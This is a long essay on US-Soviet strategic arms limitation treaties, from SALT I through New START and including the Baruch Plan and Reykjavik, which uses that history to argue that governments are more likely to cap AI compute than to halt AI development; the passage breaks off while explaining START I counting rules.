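# Capping prized weapons instead of abolishing them: strategic arms limitation and the case for ceilings on AI compute

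## Limiting weapons and abolishing them: the terms and the treaties

In strategic arms limitation, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed to limit the nuclear weapons they could fire at each other's homelands. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, and six agreements were signed between 1972 and 2010. The agreements limited missile launchers, bombers or warheads, and none set the limit at zero. The last, New START, expired in February 2026. Later that year, Outlook India (2026) reported Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates of 5,420 nuclear warheads of all kinds for Russia and 5,042 for the United States.

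If great powers cap and stabilize the weapons they prize instead of renouncing them, then governments that come to fear advanced AI will probably keep building it under ceilings, most likely on computing power. But the same history can also be used to argue for a pause in AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two AI powers, cites strategic arms limitation as evidence that rivals can reach hard agreements, though it notes that such agreements are rare. The arms limitation treaties let both sides keep their weapons, so whether they are a precedent for a pause depends on what they did, which is often described in loose terms.

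### Limitation, reduction, abolition and halt

An arms limitation agreement caps the number or type of a weapon and lets each side keep it. A reduction agreement is a limitation agreement that sets the cap below what at least one side already has, so that side must retire or destroy the excess. The same cap can affect countries differently. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, the Soviet Union would have had to give up roughly 270 launchers and bombers, while the United States was under the limit and could have built more.

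Abolition means the parties agree to hold none of a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union did this once for a whole class of missile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required them to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and by June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing and developing a missile that violated it. The treaty is an exception to the claim that states do not renounce weapons they value, although both countries still had missiles on submarines and in silos at home that could reach many of the same targets.

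In a halt, the parties stop developing, testing or building something for a time but keep what they already have. Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan examines with a model, is a halt. The United States and China would pause development of the most capable ("frontier") AI models in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Halts and limits can overlap. The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons took the form of a halt on construction. Both sides promised not to start building new fixed launchers for land-based missiles after July 1, 1972. In effect, this capped each side's launchers at whatever it then had, and both could keep and modernize their existing missiles.

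"Disarmament" can mean reducing weapons or abolishing them, and writers have stretched it to cover agreements under which arsenals grew. Around 1960, a group of strategists wanted a different term, partly because of this confusion.

### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

Their term was "arms control", and its lasting definition came from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, reproduces it in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Schelling and Halperin observed that potential enemies share some military interests. Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to keep down the costs and risks of competing in arms, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control is any military cooperation that serves those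 three interests, and cutting weapons may or may not serve them.

*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, shows most clearly how far this approach departed from disarmament. Schelling complained that officials defended every limited measure as a step toward a world without arms, when the measures then under discussion were safeguards against surprise attack, meant to preserve each side's power to strike back. He thought it an open question whether the two sides should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones, and he warned that the new approach might cost more than the old. He did not think it required trust, since two governments that openly distrust each other can still see that both would lose from a false alarm.

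Schelling also saw that this would be difficult, because judging whether a given limit does good takes close strategic analysis, and that analysis becomes outdated. A satellite that both sides welcome for its early warning may a year later look like a targeting aid for an attacker. By the time a measure is narrow enough for anyone to judge, it may favor one side too plainly for the other to sign.

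Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in Britain, gave a similar definition the same year. Krepon (2012), in *Hedley Bull*, quotes it from *The Control of the Arms Race*: "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy". Bull thought this restraint could apply to the level of arms, their character, their deployment or their use. He was more doubtful than Schelling about what it could achieve alone. He held that arms races arise from political conflicts and subside with them, that arms control can start and last only under certain political conditions, and that it cannot settle the future course of politics in advance.

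Others in the founding generation were blunter about keeping the weapons. Henry Kissinger, then an academic, wrote that the task was "not how to eliminate retaliatory forces but how to maintain an equilibrium between them". Morgenthau, who was outside this group, wrote in *Political Aspects of Disarmament* that arms control merely regulates the arms race. But he did not recommend abolition as the practical alternative, at least for conventional weapons, where he counted scores of attempts at disarmament since 1816 and two successes, one of them temporary.

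The political scientist Robert Jervis made a deeper criticism. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, he took the theory's basic postulate to be that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy itself. He accepted this, but pointed out that the classic arguments treat the two sides as interchangeable. If one side wants to expand, a measure that reassures it may also weaken the threats that restrain it. Jervis also judged that the breakthroughs of the late 1980s owed less to technical ingenuity than to changes inside the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, which is close to what Bull had predicted.

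### The vocabulary of nuclear limits

A *strategic nuclear weapon* is one that can strike the rival's homeland, either from intercontinental range or from a submarine. The SALT negotiators classed a land-based ballistic missile as intercontinental (an ICBM) if its range exceeded the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union, which SALT II puts at 5,500 kilometers. Submarine-launched missiles needed no range test, because a submarine can carry them close to their targets. Bombers were harder to classify, so SALT II listed heavy bombers by type, and the two sides argued for years over whether a new Soviet aircraft, the Backfire, belonged on the list.

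A *launcher* is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires a missile, and a *warhead* is the part of the missile that carries the nuclear explosive. Early missiles carried one warhead each, but a missile with *MIRVs* (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) carries several, each able to hit a separate target. SALT II would have allowed up to 14 warheads on a submarine missile, so a ceiling on launchers alone could still let the number of warheads grow.

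A country has *second-strike capability* if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Missiles in known silos are vulnerable to a surprise attack, while missiles on submarines at sea are much harder to find. *Strategic stability* means that neither side gains by attacking first or by rushing to build more weapons. Jervis explains how a lack of stability can start a war that nobody wants. If striking first brings a large advantage and war looks likely, even a peaceful government may attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Its preparations alarm the other side, which then prepares too. Land-based missiles with MIRVs make this worse, because each one can threaten several silos and is a tempting target in its own silo.

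*Breakout* is a rapid move past an agreed limit, secret or open, to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. The danger depends on how soon the other side finds out and how long the advantage takes to matter. The first SALT agreement let a party legally withdraw, on six months' notice, if it judged its supreme interests to be in jeopardy. Gan uses "breakout" for a secret advance during an AI pause.

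A *training run* is the computation in which a developer builds an AI model, passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numerical settings until its output improves. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Gan includes an AI laboratory's chips, data centers and electricity in the term, and divides the use of compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. These uses compete for the same chips, which, unlike missile silos, can be switched from one job to another.

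A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran continuously for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days. A limit on the size of a run therefore differs from a limit on how many chips a country may own, much as a limit on warheads differs from a limit on launchers.

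### The six treaties

The table lists the agreements on strategic offensive weapons. The SALT entries follow the treaty texts and the official-style histories printed with them in the Aerospace Corporation's copies of the *Interim Agreement* (2021) and the SALT II treaty (2021). The New START ceilings come from the State Department's *New START* page. The START I, START II and SORT entries come mainly from the Arms Control Association's summary.

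| Treaty | Date signed | Main ceiling for each side | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 26, 1972 | Freeze on land-based launchers (1,054 US, about 1,618 Soviet); at most 710 US and 950 Soviet submarine launchers | In force October 1972; expired October 1977 |
| SALT II | June 18, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981 | Never ratified; both sides pledged to observe it; the US dropped its pledge in May 1986 |
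| START I | July 31, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules | In force December 1994; expired December 5, 2009 |
| START II | January 3, 1993 | 3,000–3,500 deployed warheads; no multiple warheads on land-based missiles | Never entered into force; Russia withdrew in 2002 |
| SORT (Moscow Treaty) | May 24, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads | In force June 2003; New START replaced it in February 2011 |
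| New START | April 8, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | In force February 2011; Russia suspended participation in February 2023; expired February 5, 2026 |

The figures of 1,054 and 1,618 do not appear in the articles of the Interim Agreement. The articles only forbid new construction, and the Soviet figure was an estimate of the silos that were finished or being built. The agreement's drafters meant it as a temporary measure while talks continued, and it did not limit bombers, warheads or mobile land-based missiles. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers of both kinds than the United States. President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, agreed on equal totals in the framework for SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974.

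Later treaties lowered the ceilings. START I allowed 1,600 missiles and bombers, down from 2,250 in SALT II, and New START allowed 700 deployed. The warhead ceiling fell from 6,000 under START I to 1,550 under New START, which the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* calculates as a 74 percent drop. These comparisons are rough because each treaty had its own counting rules, and New START counted a bomber as a single warhead. Still, the later treaties went beyond limitation by requiring both countries to shrink their deployed forces, though each kept enough to destroy the other.

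The last column of the table shows that two of the six treaties never entered into force. SORT did, but its only limit was due to apply on December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was to expire, and New START replaced it before then. The other three, whose ceilings did apply while they were in force, lasted five, fifteen and fifteen years. No treaty ceiling on these weapons was in force between October 1977 and December 1994, though for part of that time the two governments said they would respect SALT II, which the US Senate had not approved. A second gap ran from the end of START I to the start of New START. In the nearly 54 years between the first signature and the last expiry, a ceiling was legally in force for about 35. Both START I and New START gave the two sides seven years to come down to their limits.

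The timing of the treaties gives some support to both Schelling's optimism and Bull's caution. The United States and the Soviet Union reached the SALT agreements while openly hostile, which supports Schelling's view that enemies can cooperate without trust. But SALT II stalled in the Senate after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, which had nothing to do with how many missiles either side had, and the first treaty to require large cuts on both sides came in July 1991, in the last months of the Soviet Union.

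This does not yet show that prized weapons are usually limited rather than abolished. All six treaties concern the same two countries and the same few kinds of weapon, and they were chosen because they are limitation agreements. The list leaves out the INF Treaty and the talks that failed, such as those on START III. The two presidents agreed a framework for that treaty in 1997 that would have covered the destruction of warheads as well as missiles. The signatories had also not formally given up on abolition. The preamble of SALT II names general and complete disarmament as their goal, though the treaty's articles allow each side 2,250 strategic delivery vehicles.

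## Why rivals agree on a number more readily than on zero

Washington and Moscow have twice seriously discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, in 1946 and in 1986. Both times the talks stalled over what each side could safely give up before it knew the other had done the same.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had very few. That March a State Department committee under Dean Acheson published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a detailed scheme for international control largely written by a panel led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the panel thought inspection alone could not work. The panel instead proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. The agency would spread the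 plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch made it tougher. In his speech of June 14, 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he proposed that nations first agree on a system of control, put it into operation and set punishments for violators, which no great power could veto in the Security Council. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its technical knowledge. Baruch argued that speed mattered because a country that seized one of the proposed control agency's plants might build a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

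Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and punish violations under their own laws. By August, according to a press report in Papers Past, *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, Gromyko was saying that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated. Another Papers Past report, *SOVIET'S PROPOSAL*, records that the delegate Eelco van Kleffens had already answered him by pointing out that thirty countries signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, and that the major states then built up great stocks of both kinds of weapon.

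Each order left one side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its uranium deposits and laboratories to a survey while American factories went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the plan asked them to show both at the start. If the Americans then lost interest, they would still have their bombs and would also know where to aim them. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Americans were also bringing their army home from Europe and counted on the bomb to offset Soviet troops there.

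Dividing the process into smaller stages could not fully solve this, because the United States could rebuild a bomb if the deal failed, but the Soviet Union could not make its secrets secret again. Zaidi and Dafoe add that any monitoring open enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its security. Much of the public argument was instead about the veto. Critics such as Acheson thought the veto was irrelevant, since a serious violation would end the treaty and leave the other members free to act, with or without the Council.

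The Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without the dispute over order. Cables from Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. His government could therefore change its position on inspection when that suited it. But Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail and that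 better diplomacy would not have saved it.

The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that rivals agree more easily on a number than on zero. The two sides could not have agreed on a common number when one had bombs and the other had none. Moscow did turn down something like a number in 1948, when a draft directive told the Soviet delegation that quotas on atomic production were useless without a ban on the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, reports that writers on AI governance have nonetheless tended to take the plan's failure as a caution.

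### Reykjavik and missile defense

Forty years later both countries had thousands of warheads. In January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Many American officials dismissed this as propaganda, but Ronald Reagan welcomed it (National Security Archive, *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan*, 2016). The two men met in Reykjavik, Iceland, that October.

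*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) sets the American and Soviet transcripts of the summit side by side, and they differ in wording but do not contradict each other. American officials expected, at best, to agree on a limit for ballistic missile warheads between their own proposal of 5,500 and the Soviet proposal of 6,400. Gorbachev went much further, offering to halve all strategic weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe if both sides promised to stay for ten years in the 1972 ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defenses. The Americans answered with a plan to halve strategic arsenals in five years and eliminate all ballistic missiles in the next five, after which either side could deploy defenses. By the last afternoon, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, were telling Gorbachev that they would welcome the end of all nuclear weapons.

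They parted without an agreement because of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's program to develop defenses against missiles, some of them in space. Gorbachev wanted to confine its testing to laboratories during the ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan saw SDI as insurance against a cheat or a madman after the missiles were eliminated, and compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons. Gorbachev feared that the United States would use SDI to put weapons in space and perhaps to strike first.

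Gorbachev's scientists had told him that the Soviet Union could defeat missile defenses cheaply with extra warheads and decoys, but this works only for a country that still has missiles to carry them. A defense able to stop 50 warheads would hardly matter to a country with thousands. If both sides scrapped their missiles, however, and one secretly kept a few, the other might rebuild 50 in a hurry, and the same defense, in the cheater's hands, would stop them all. Reagan wanted a defense because cheating would be dangerous at zero, and Gorbachev could not let him have one for the same reason. During the overnight talks, Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the Americans that their offer required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept it.

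Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that the leaders almost reached a deal. The documents show that by October 30 Gorbachev was ready to allow testing in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. But they also show that Reagan had little support at home. The directive he signed in November left out his statements about eliminating all nuclear weapons and kept only the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that even eliminating those missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces.

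The two governments made more progress when they returned to partial measures. Gorbachev stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on SDI in 1987, and the INF Treaty followed that December. In 1989 the Soviets stopped requiring an agreement on missile defense before signing START I. That treaty limited each side to 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, below both figures proposed before Reykjavik. Negotiators could adjust a number until both sides accepted it, and they could leave the dispute over defenses unsettled because each side would keep enough missiles to get through any defense then in prospect.

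### The arithmetic of cheating

Suppose that two countries agree to hold the same number of warheads, and one of them hides 100 more.

| Warheads each side may keep | Cheater's total | Cheater's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 (the New START ceiling) | 1,650 | 6 percent |
| 500 | 600 | 20 percent |
| 100 | 200 | 100 percent |
| 0 | 100 | a monopoly |

A rival that cheats by keeping 100 extra warheads gains more when the limit is lower. Percentages understate the difference, because what matters is whether the honest side can still retaliate. Suppose the honest side has 1,550 warheads, with 400 on submarines that the rival cannot find. The rival can aim its extra warheads at silos and air bases, but it cannot hit the 400 at sea. Now suppose the honest side has 100 warheads, with 25 on a single submarine at sea. The rival has enough warheads to aim two at every target on land, and if it also sinks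 the submarine, the honest side cannot retaliate. At a limit of zero, the honest side has nothing to retaliate with even before an attack.

The value of retaliation also levels off. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, former analysts in Robert McNamara's Pentagon, published the department's estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 100 one-megaton warheads reached Soviet cities, they would destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry and kill 15 percent of the population. With 400 warheads, the figures rose to 76 and 30 percent. Doubling the force to 800 added one point to the industrial damage and nine points to the share of the population killed. A government with a secure second-strike capability therefore loses little by accepting a ceiling, and a rival that exceeds the ceiling gains little. Zaidi and Dafoe list this plateau among the differences between nuclear weapons and AI, whose strategic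 value has no obvious plateau.

By this reasoning neither side should have wanted thousands of warheads, but both built them, partly because planners also aimed at the other side's missiles, so each new enemy silo added a target. Extra warheads are worth little for threatening cities but considerably more for destroying an arsenal before it can be launched. Their low value against cities explains why political leaders could live with a ceiling, but it does not mean that their generals thought the extra weapons useless.

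Verification has to become more exact as the limit falls. New START's inspectors could tolerate a great deal of uncertainty. The Stockholm institute estimates that the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000 warheads, which means that over 3,000 on each side, some of them retired, lay outside the treaty's ceiling. Both governments accepted this because neither could use the uncounted warheads to disarm the other. At a limit of zero, inspectors would have to find the last few warheads, which are small. Schelling remarked that the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

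Inspectors could not rely on old records either, because even a government's honest audit of itself can leave a large gap. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account of all the plutonium the country had made or acquired since 1944, about 111 tonnes, and found that its books and its stores differed by 2.8 tonnes. It attributed the gap largely to imprecise measurement and record-keeping. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb takes 8 kilograms, so the gap is equivalent to 350 bombs.

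### The dispute over a world without nuclear weapons

When abolition regained support after 2007, including from Kissinger and Shultz, Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, complained that almost nobody had asked why such a world would be safer. He thought the useful way to define "having the bomb" was by a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how quickly. Abolition would lengthen that schedule for former nuclear powers, but it could not remove their knowledge. The world had no nuclear weapons in 1939 either, and a government invented and used them before the war ended.

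Schelling then imagined a major war, or the approach of one, among countries that had disarmed. Every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild their weapons, and so would start rebuilding its own. The first to get a few weapons might use them on its enemies' laboratories and stocks, or threaten to unless they admitted its inspectors. Governments would prepare for this in peacetime by keeping rebuilding plans ready to start at once and choosing targets among the enemy's facilities. He called this "a nervous world". He did not object to deep reductions, and thought the prospects for them were good.

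The political scientist Charles Glaser made a different argument against abolition in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998). Abolition would be safe only if the major powers were on good terms, but then their remaining weapons would pose little danger and abolition would gain little. If they are on bad terms, abolition is dangerous, because they will suspect one another of cheating and may race to rearm. The argument is strong for relations between the major powers, but it applies less to accidents, which can happen between countries that are not enemies.

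The writer Jonathan Schell had given the most ambitious reply in *The Abolition* (1984). He accepted that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, and proposed using it to deter cheating. If every former nuclear power kept the ability to rebuild, a cheater would know that its victim could soon strike back, much as a country with missiles can now. A cheater with 100 hidden warheads would have to win whatever it wanted before the other side rebuilt. Schelling suggested something similar in 2009, that former nuclear powers might make it known that they would match any rearmament at once. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel had been thinking along these lines when it proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries.

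Schell and Schelling differ over whether the factories would survive an attack. Inspectors need to know where the plants are, so an attacker would know too. Governments could bury the plants or build many of them, but they could then rebuild their weapons faster. Faster rebuilding leaves a cheater less time to exploit its lead, which could last a year if rebuilding took that long. But if rebuilding took only a week, each side in a crisis would have just days to decide whether the other had already started. Schell's scheme needs a rebuilding time that avoids both dangers, and it is not clear that one exists.

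In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, George Perkovich and James Acton addressed the practical objections to abolition. They argued that governments could start working on verification problems well before zero, such as how to confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. They conceded that verification would never be perfect, so they gave as much attention to enforcement and to whether states should keep some capacity to rebuild as a hedge. A cheating government would have to hide its nuclear material and also keep its scientists, engineers and delivery crews quiet. Schelling himself thought that a whistle-blower was the one thing such a government would have to fear.

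Supporters of abolition can also point out that its critics compare a zero that works badly with a deterrent that never fails. If the yearly chance of nuclear war between armed rivals were half a percent, the chance of at least one such war in a century would be about 39 percent. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't rule out a risk of that size, which would leave about two chances in three of getting through 81 years without one. A war fought with a few hastily built bombs would also kill far fewer people than one fought with thousands. Whether zero is safer depends on how much more likely nuclear war would become if countries disarmed, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

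In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use them. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties. The drafters addressed the old dispute over sequence by letting a nuclear power either disarm before joining or join first and destroy its weapons by a deadline, which the parties later set at ten years. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the agreement on zero is so far only among countries that already had no nuclear weapons. The treaty's supporters hope to stigmatize the weapons over time, as earlier campaigns did with land mines, and that strategy does not require the nuclear powers' consent at the start.

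### The states that gave up nuclear weapons

Four governments have renounced nuclear weapons that they had built or inherited. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had made six bombs and dismantled them. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and international inspectors compared its production records with its remaining uranium and found no sign that it had kept any back. A program of six bombs was easier to account for than 111 tonnes of plutonium. South Africa also had no nuclear-armed rival whose promises it needed to check, and the bombs had lost their purpose, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet Union was in retreat. De Klerk's government was isolated, and some historians think that it also did not want to leave the bombs to its successor.

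Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet strategic weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Ukraine had about 1,900 warheads, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus 81. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so none had a working deterrent, although Ukraine might eventually have acquired one. All three agreed in 1992 to give the weapons up, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Ukraine held out longest and obtained fuel for its power stations and, in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, a pledge from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders.

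None of the four gave up a second-strike force in exchange for a rival's promise to do the same. Ukraine did disarm in return for security assurances, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Any government offered a similar deal will now have that example to consider.

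## What SALT, START and New START counted, and how much they restrained

Once Washington and Moscow had decided to keep their nuclear weapons, they had to agree on what to count, and each side could keep adding whatever they left out. In 1972 their negotiators counted missile launchers. By 1990 the two countries together had slightly fewer launchers and bombers than in 1972, but more than twice as many warheads. The START treaties counted warheads, under rules that overcounted them for some weapons and undercounted them for others.

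### SALT I and the growth of warheads

The Interim Agreement of 1972 limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Satellites can photograph a silo, which takes many months to build and stays in place, and a missile submarine when it leaves the shipyard, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites rather than inspectors, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains, and they promised not to interfere with each other's checks.

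The United States started with 656 submarine missile tubes and the Soviet Union with 740. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, they could go up to 710 and 950 only by scrapping an older launcher for each new tube. By 1978, the Soviet Union had retired its two oldest types of land-based missile, which had 209 launchers.

Both sides could also put new missiles in old silos, as long as they did not significantly enlarge the silos or convert silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones, according to the official commentary that the Aerospace Corporation reproduces. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its SS-11 missiles, which mostly carried one warhead, with the much heavier SS-19, which carried up to six. American negotiators had announced a definition of a heavy missile in 1972, but the Soviets never accepted it.

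Most of the growth came from MIRVs. Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*, estimated both arsenals year by year for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. At the end of 1969 the United States had 1,710 launchers, made up of 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 submarine missiles, with 1,700 warheads on them. In 1970 the Air Force began replacing older Minuteman missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. By July 1975 it had 550 of these, which raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650. In 1971 the Navy began replacing the Polaris missiles in its submarines with Poseidons, which could carry ten warheads. By the end of 1978 it had Poseidons in 496 tubes, or 4,960 warheads at ten each. The United States still had 1,710 launchers, but they now carried 7,264 warheads.

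The Poseidon figure is a maximum. Norris and Cochran note that the missiles probably averaged nine warheads at the time, for a total of about 4,460. An official British list in Hansard (1980), the record of Parliament, also gives three warheads for a Minuteman III and ten for a Poseidon, and up to ten for the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile.

Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, proposed in 1969 that both sides stop where they were, with no new launchers, no missile defenses and no MIRVs. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, reconstructs the dispute from American archives. Smith argued that both countries already had enough missiles to retaliate. MIRVs were mainly meant to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, and that reason for building them would disappear if Moscow froze its defenses. If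 the talks left a weapon out, he warned, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". According to an American analysis from 1969, 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could aim 3,200 warheads at Minuteman silos.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium implied trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon, who wanted to keep the American lead in MIRVs, forbade Smith to present the plan. Congress kept pressing for a ban, so in 1970 the White House offered one that depended on on-site inspections, expecting Moscow to refuse. The Soviet delegation refused and proposed a ban on producing and deploying MIRVs that would have allowed testing. The Americans had been testing MIRVs since 1968 and the Soviets still needed to test theirs, so each offer suited the side that made it. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's plan.

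In June 1972 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. He expected the American lead in warheads to last through the agreement's five years even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs, and it did. At the end of 1977 the United States had 10,810 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union 4,242. But the Soviet Union already had more warheads on land-based missiles. By the end of 1980 it had 5,002 to the American 2,144, even though it had fewer land-based launchers than in 1972. These missiles worried American planners more than the rest of the Soviet force because land-based missiles were then the most accurate.

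| | US launchers and bombers | US warheads | Soviet launchers and bombers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2,167 | 7,873 | 2,247 | 2,550 |
| 1979 | 2,086 | 10,800 | 2,548 | 6,700 |
| 1990 | 1,847 | 12,304 | 2,448 | 11,252 |

The Soviet warhead figures come from *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), a revised edition. The American warhead total for 1990 comes from the Naval Submarine League, and the other figures come from Norris and Cochran's earlier work. The Pentagon's public estimates show the same rise but were lower, at 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972, and 9,200 and 5,000 at the start of 1979. Norris and Cochran attribute the gap partly to secrecy, because a full count of bomber weapons would have revealed too much about American war plans.

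### SALT II: ceilings inside ceilings

Many in Washington disliked the higher Soviet numbers in SALT I, and Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask for equal levels in any later treaty. At Vladivostok in 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed on 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side. The unit was still the launcher, but launchers for missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) now had their own ceiling of 1,320. This ceiling was generous, since Norris and Cochran's tables show 802 American missiles with MIRVs in service at the end of that year and no Soviet ones. By November 1975 the two delegations had a joint draft, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), with a separate article on MIRVs and a protocol on verifying their number.

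Jimmy Carter, who became president in January 1977, wanted deeper cuts. In March his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, went to Moscow and proposed limiting each side to 1,800 to 2,000 launchers and bombers, of which 1,100 to 1,200 could have MIRVs. Each side could have up to 550 land-based missiles with MIRVs, and the Soviet Union would cut its heavy missiles from 308 to 150. Brezhnev and Gromyko, by then foreign minister, rejected the proposal within days. They also rejected a fallback that would have kept the Vladivostok numbers and postponed the disputes over cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber.

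The Soviet leaders had regarded the Vladivostok numbers as settled. The new, lower limits would also have restricted them more than the United States. The United States had exactly 550 Minuteman IIIs and no modern heavy missiles, so it would have given up future programs but kept all its land-based missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union was building toward more than 800 such missiles and had most of its warheads on land. Two sides that have built different forces find it harder to agree on a lower limit, even when it is the same for both.

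SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979, stayed close to the Vladivostok terms. It set a final ceiling of 2,250 launchers and bombers for each side. Within that ceiling, missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles could total at most 1,320. At most 1,200 of these could be missiles, and at most 820 of the missiles could be on land. The treaty also limited warheads for the first time, though only per missile. A new land-based missile could carry no more than ten, and neither side could add warheads to its existing types of missile.

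The negotiators needed counting rules for this because satellite images could not show whether a missile carried MIRVs or a single warhead. They relied on flight tests, which both sides watched with radar and other sensors. If either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The Soviet Union also had to count every silo in two missile fields in Ukraine as holding MIRVed missiles, because the silos for single-warhead missiles there looked too much like those for MIRVs. Norris and Cochran report that the American Trident C-4 counted as having seven warheads because tests before May 1979 had released no more than seven, although the Navy had designed it for eight and planned to deploy it that way.

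### START I and START II: warheads by rule

By the 1980s, a silo could hold from one to ten warheads, so the number of launchers was a poor measure of an arsenal's size. START I kept a ceiling on launchers and added one on warheads. To count warheads, the two sides agreed on a number for each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of missiles of that type deployed. A new type was counted as carrying the largest number of warheads in any of its flight tests, according to the treaty text in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I Treaty*.

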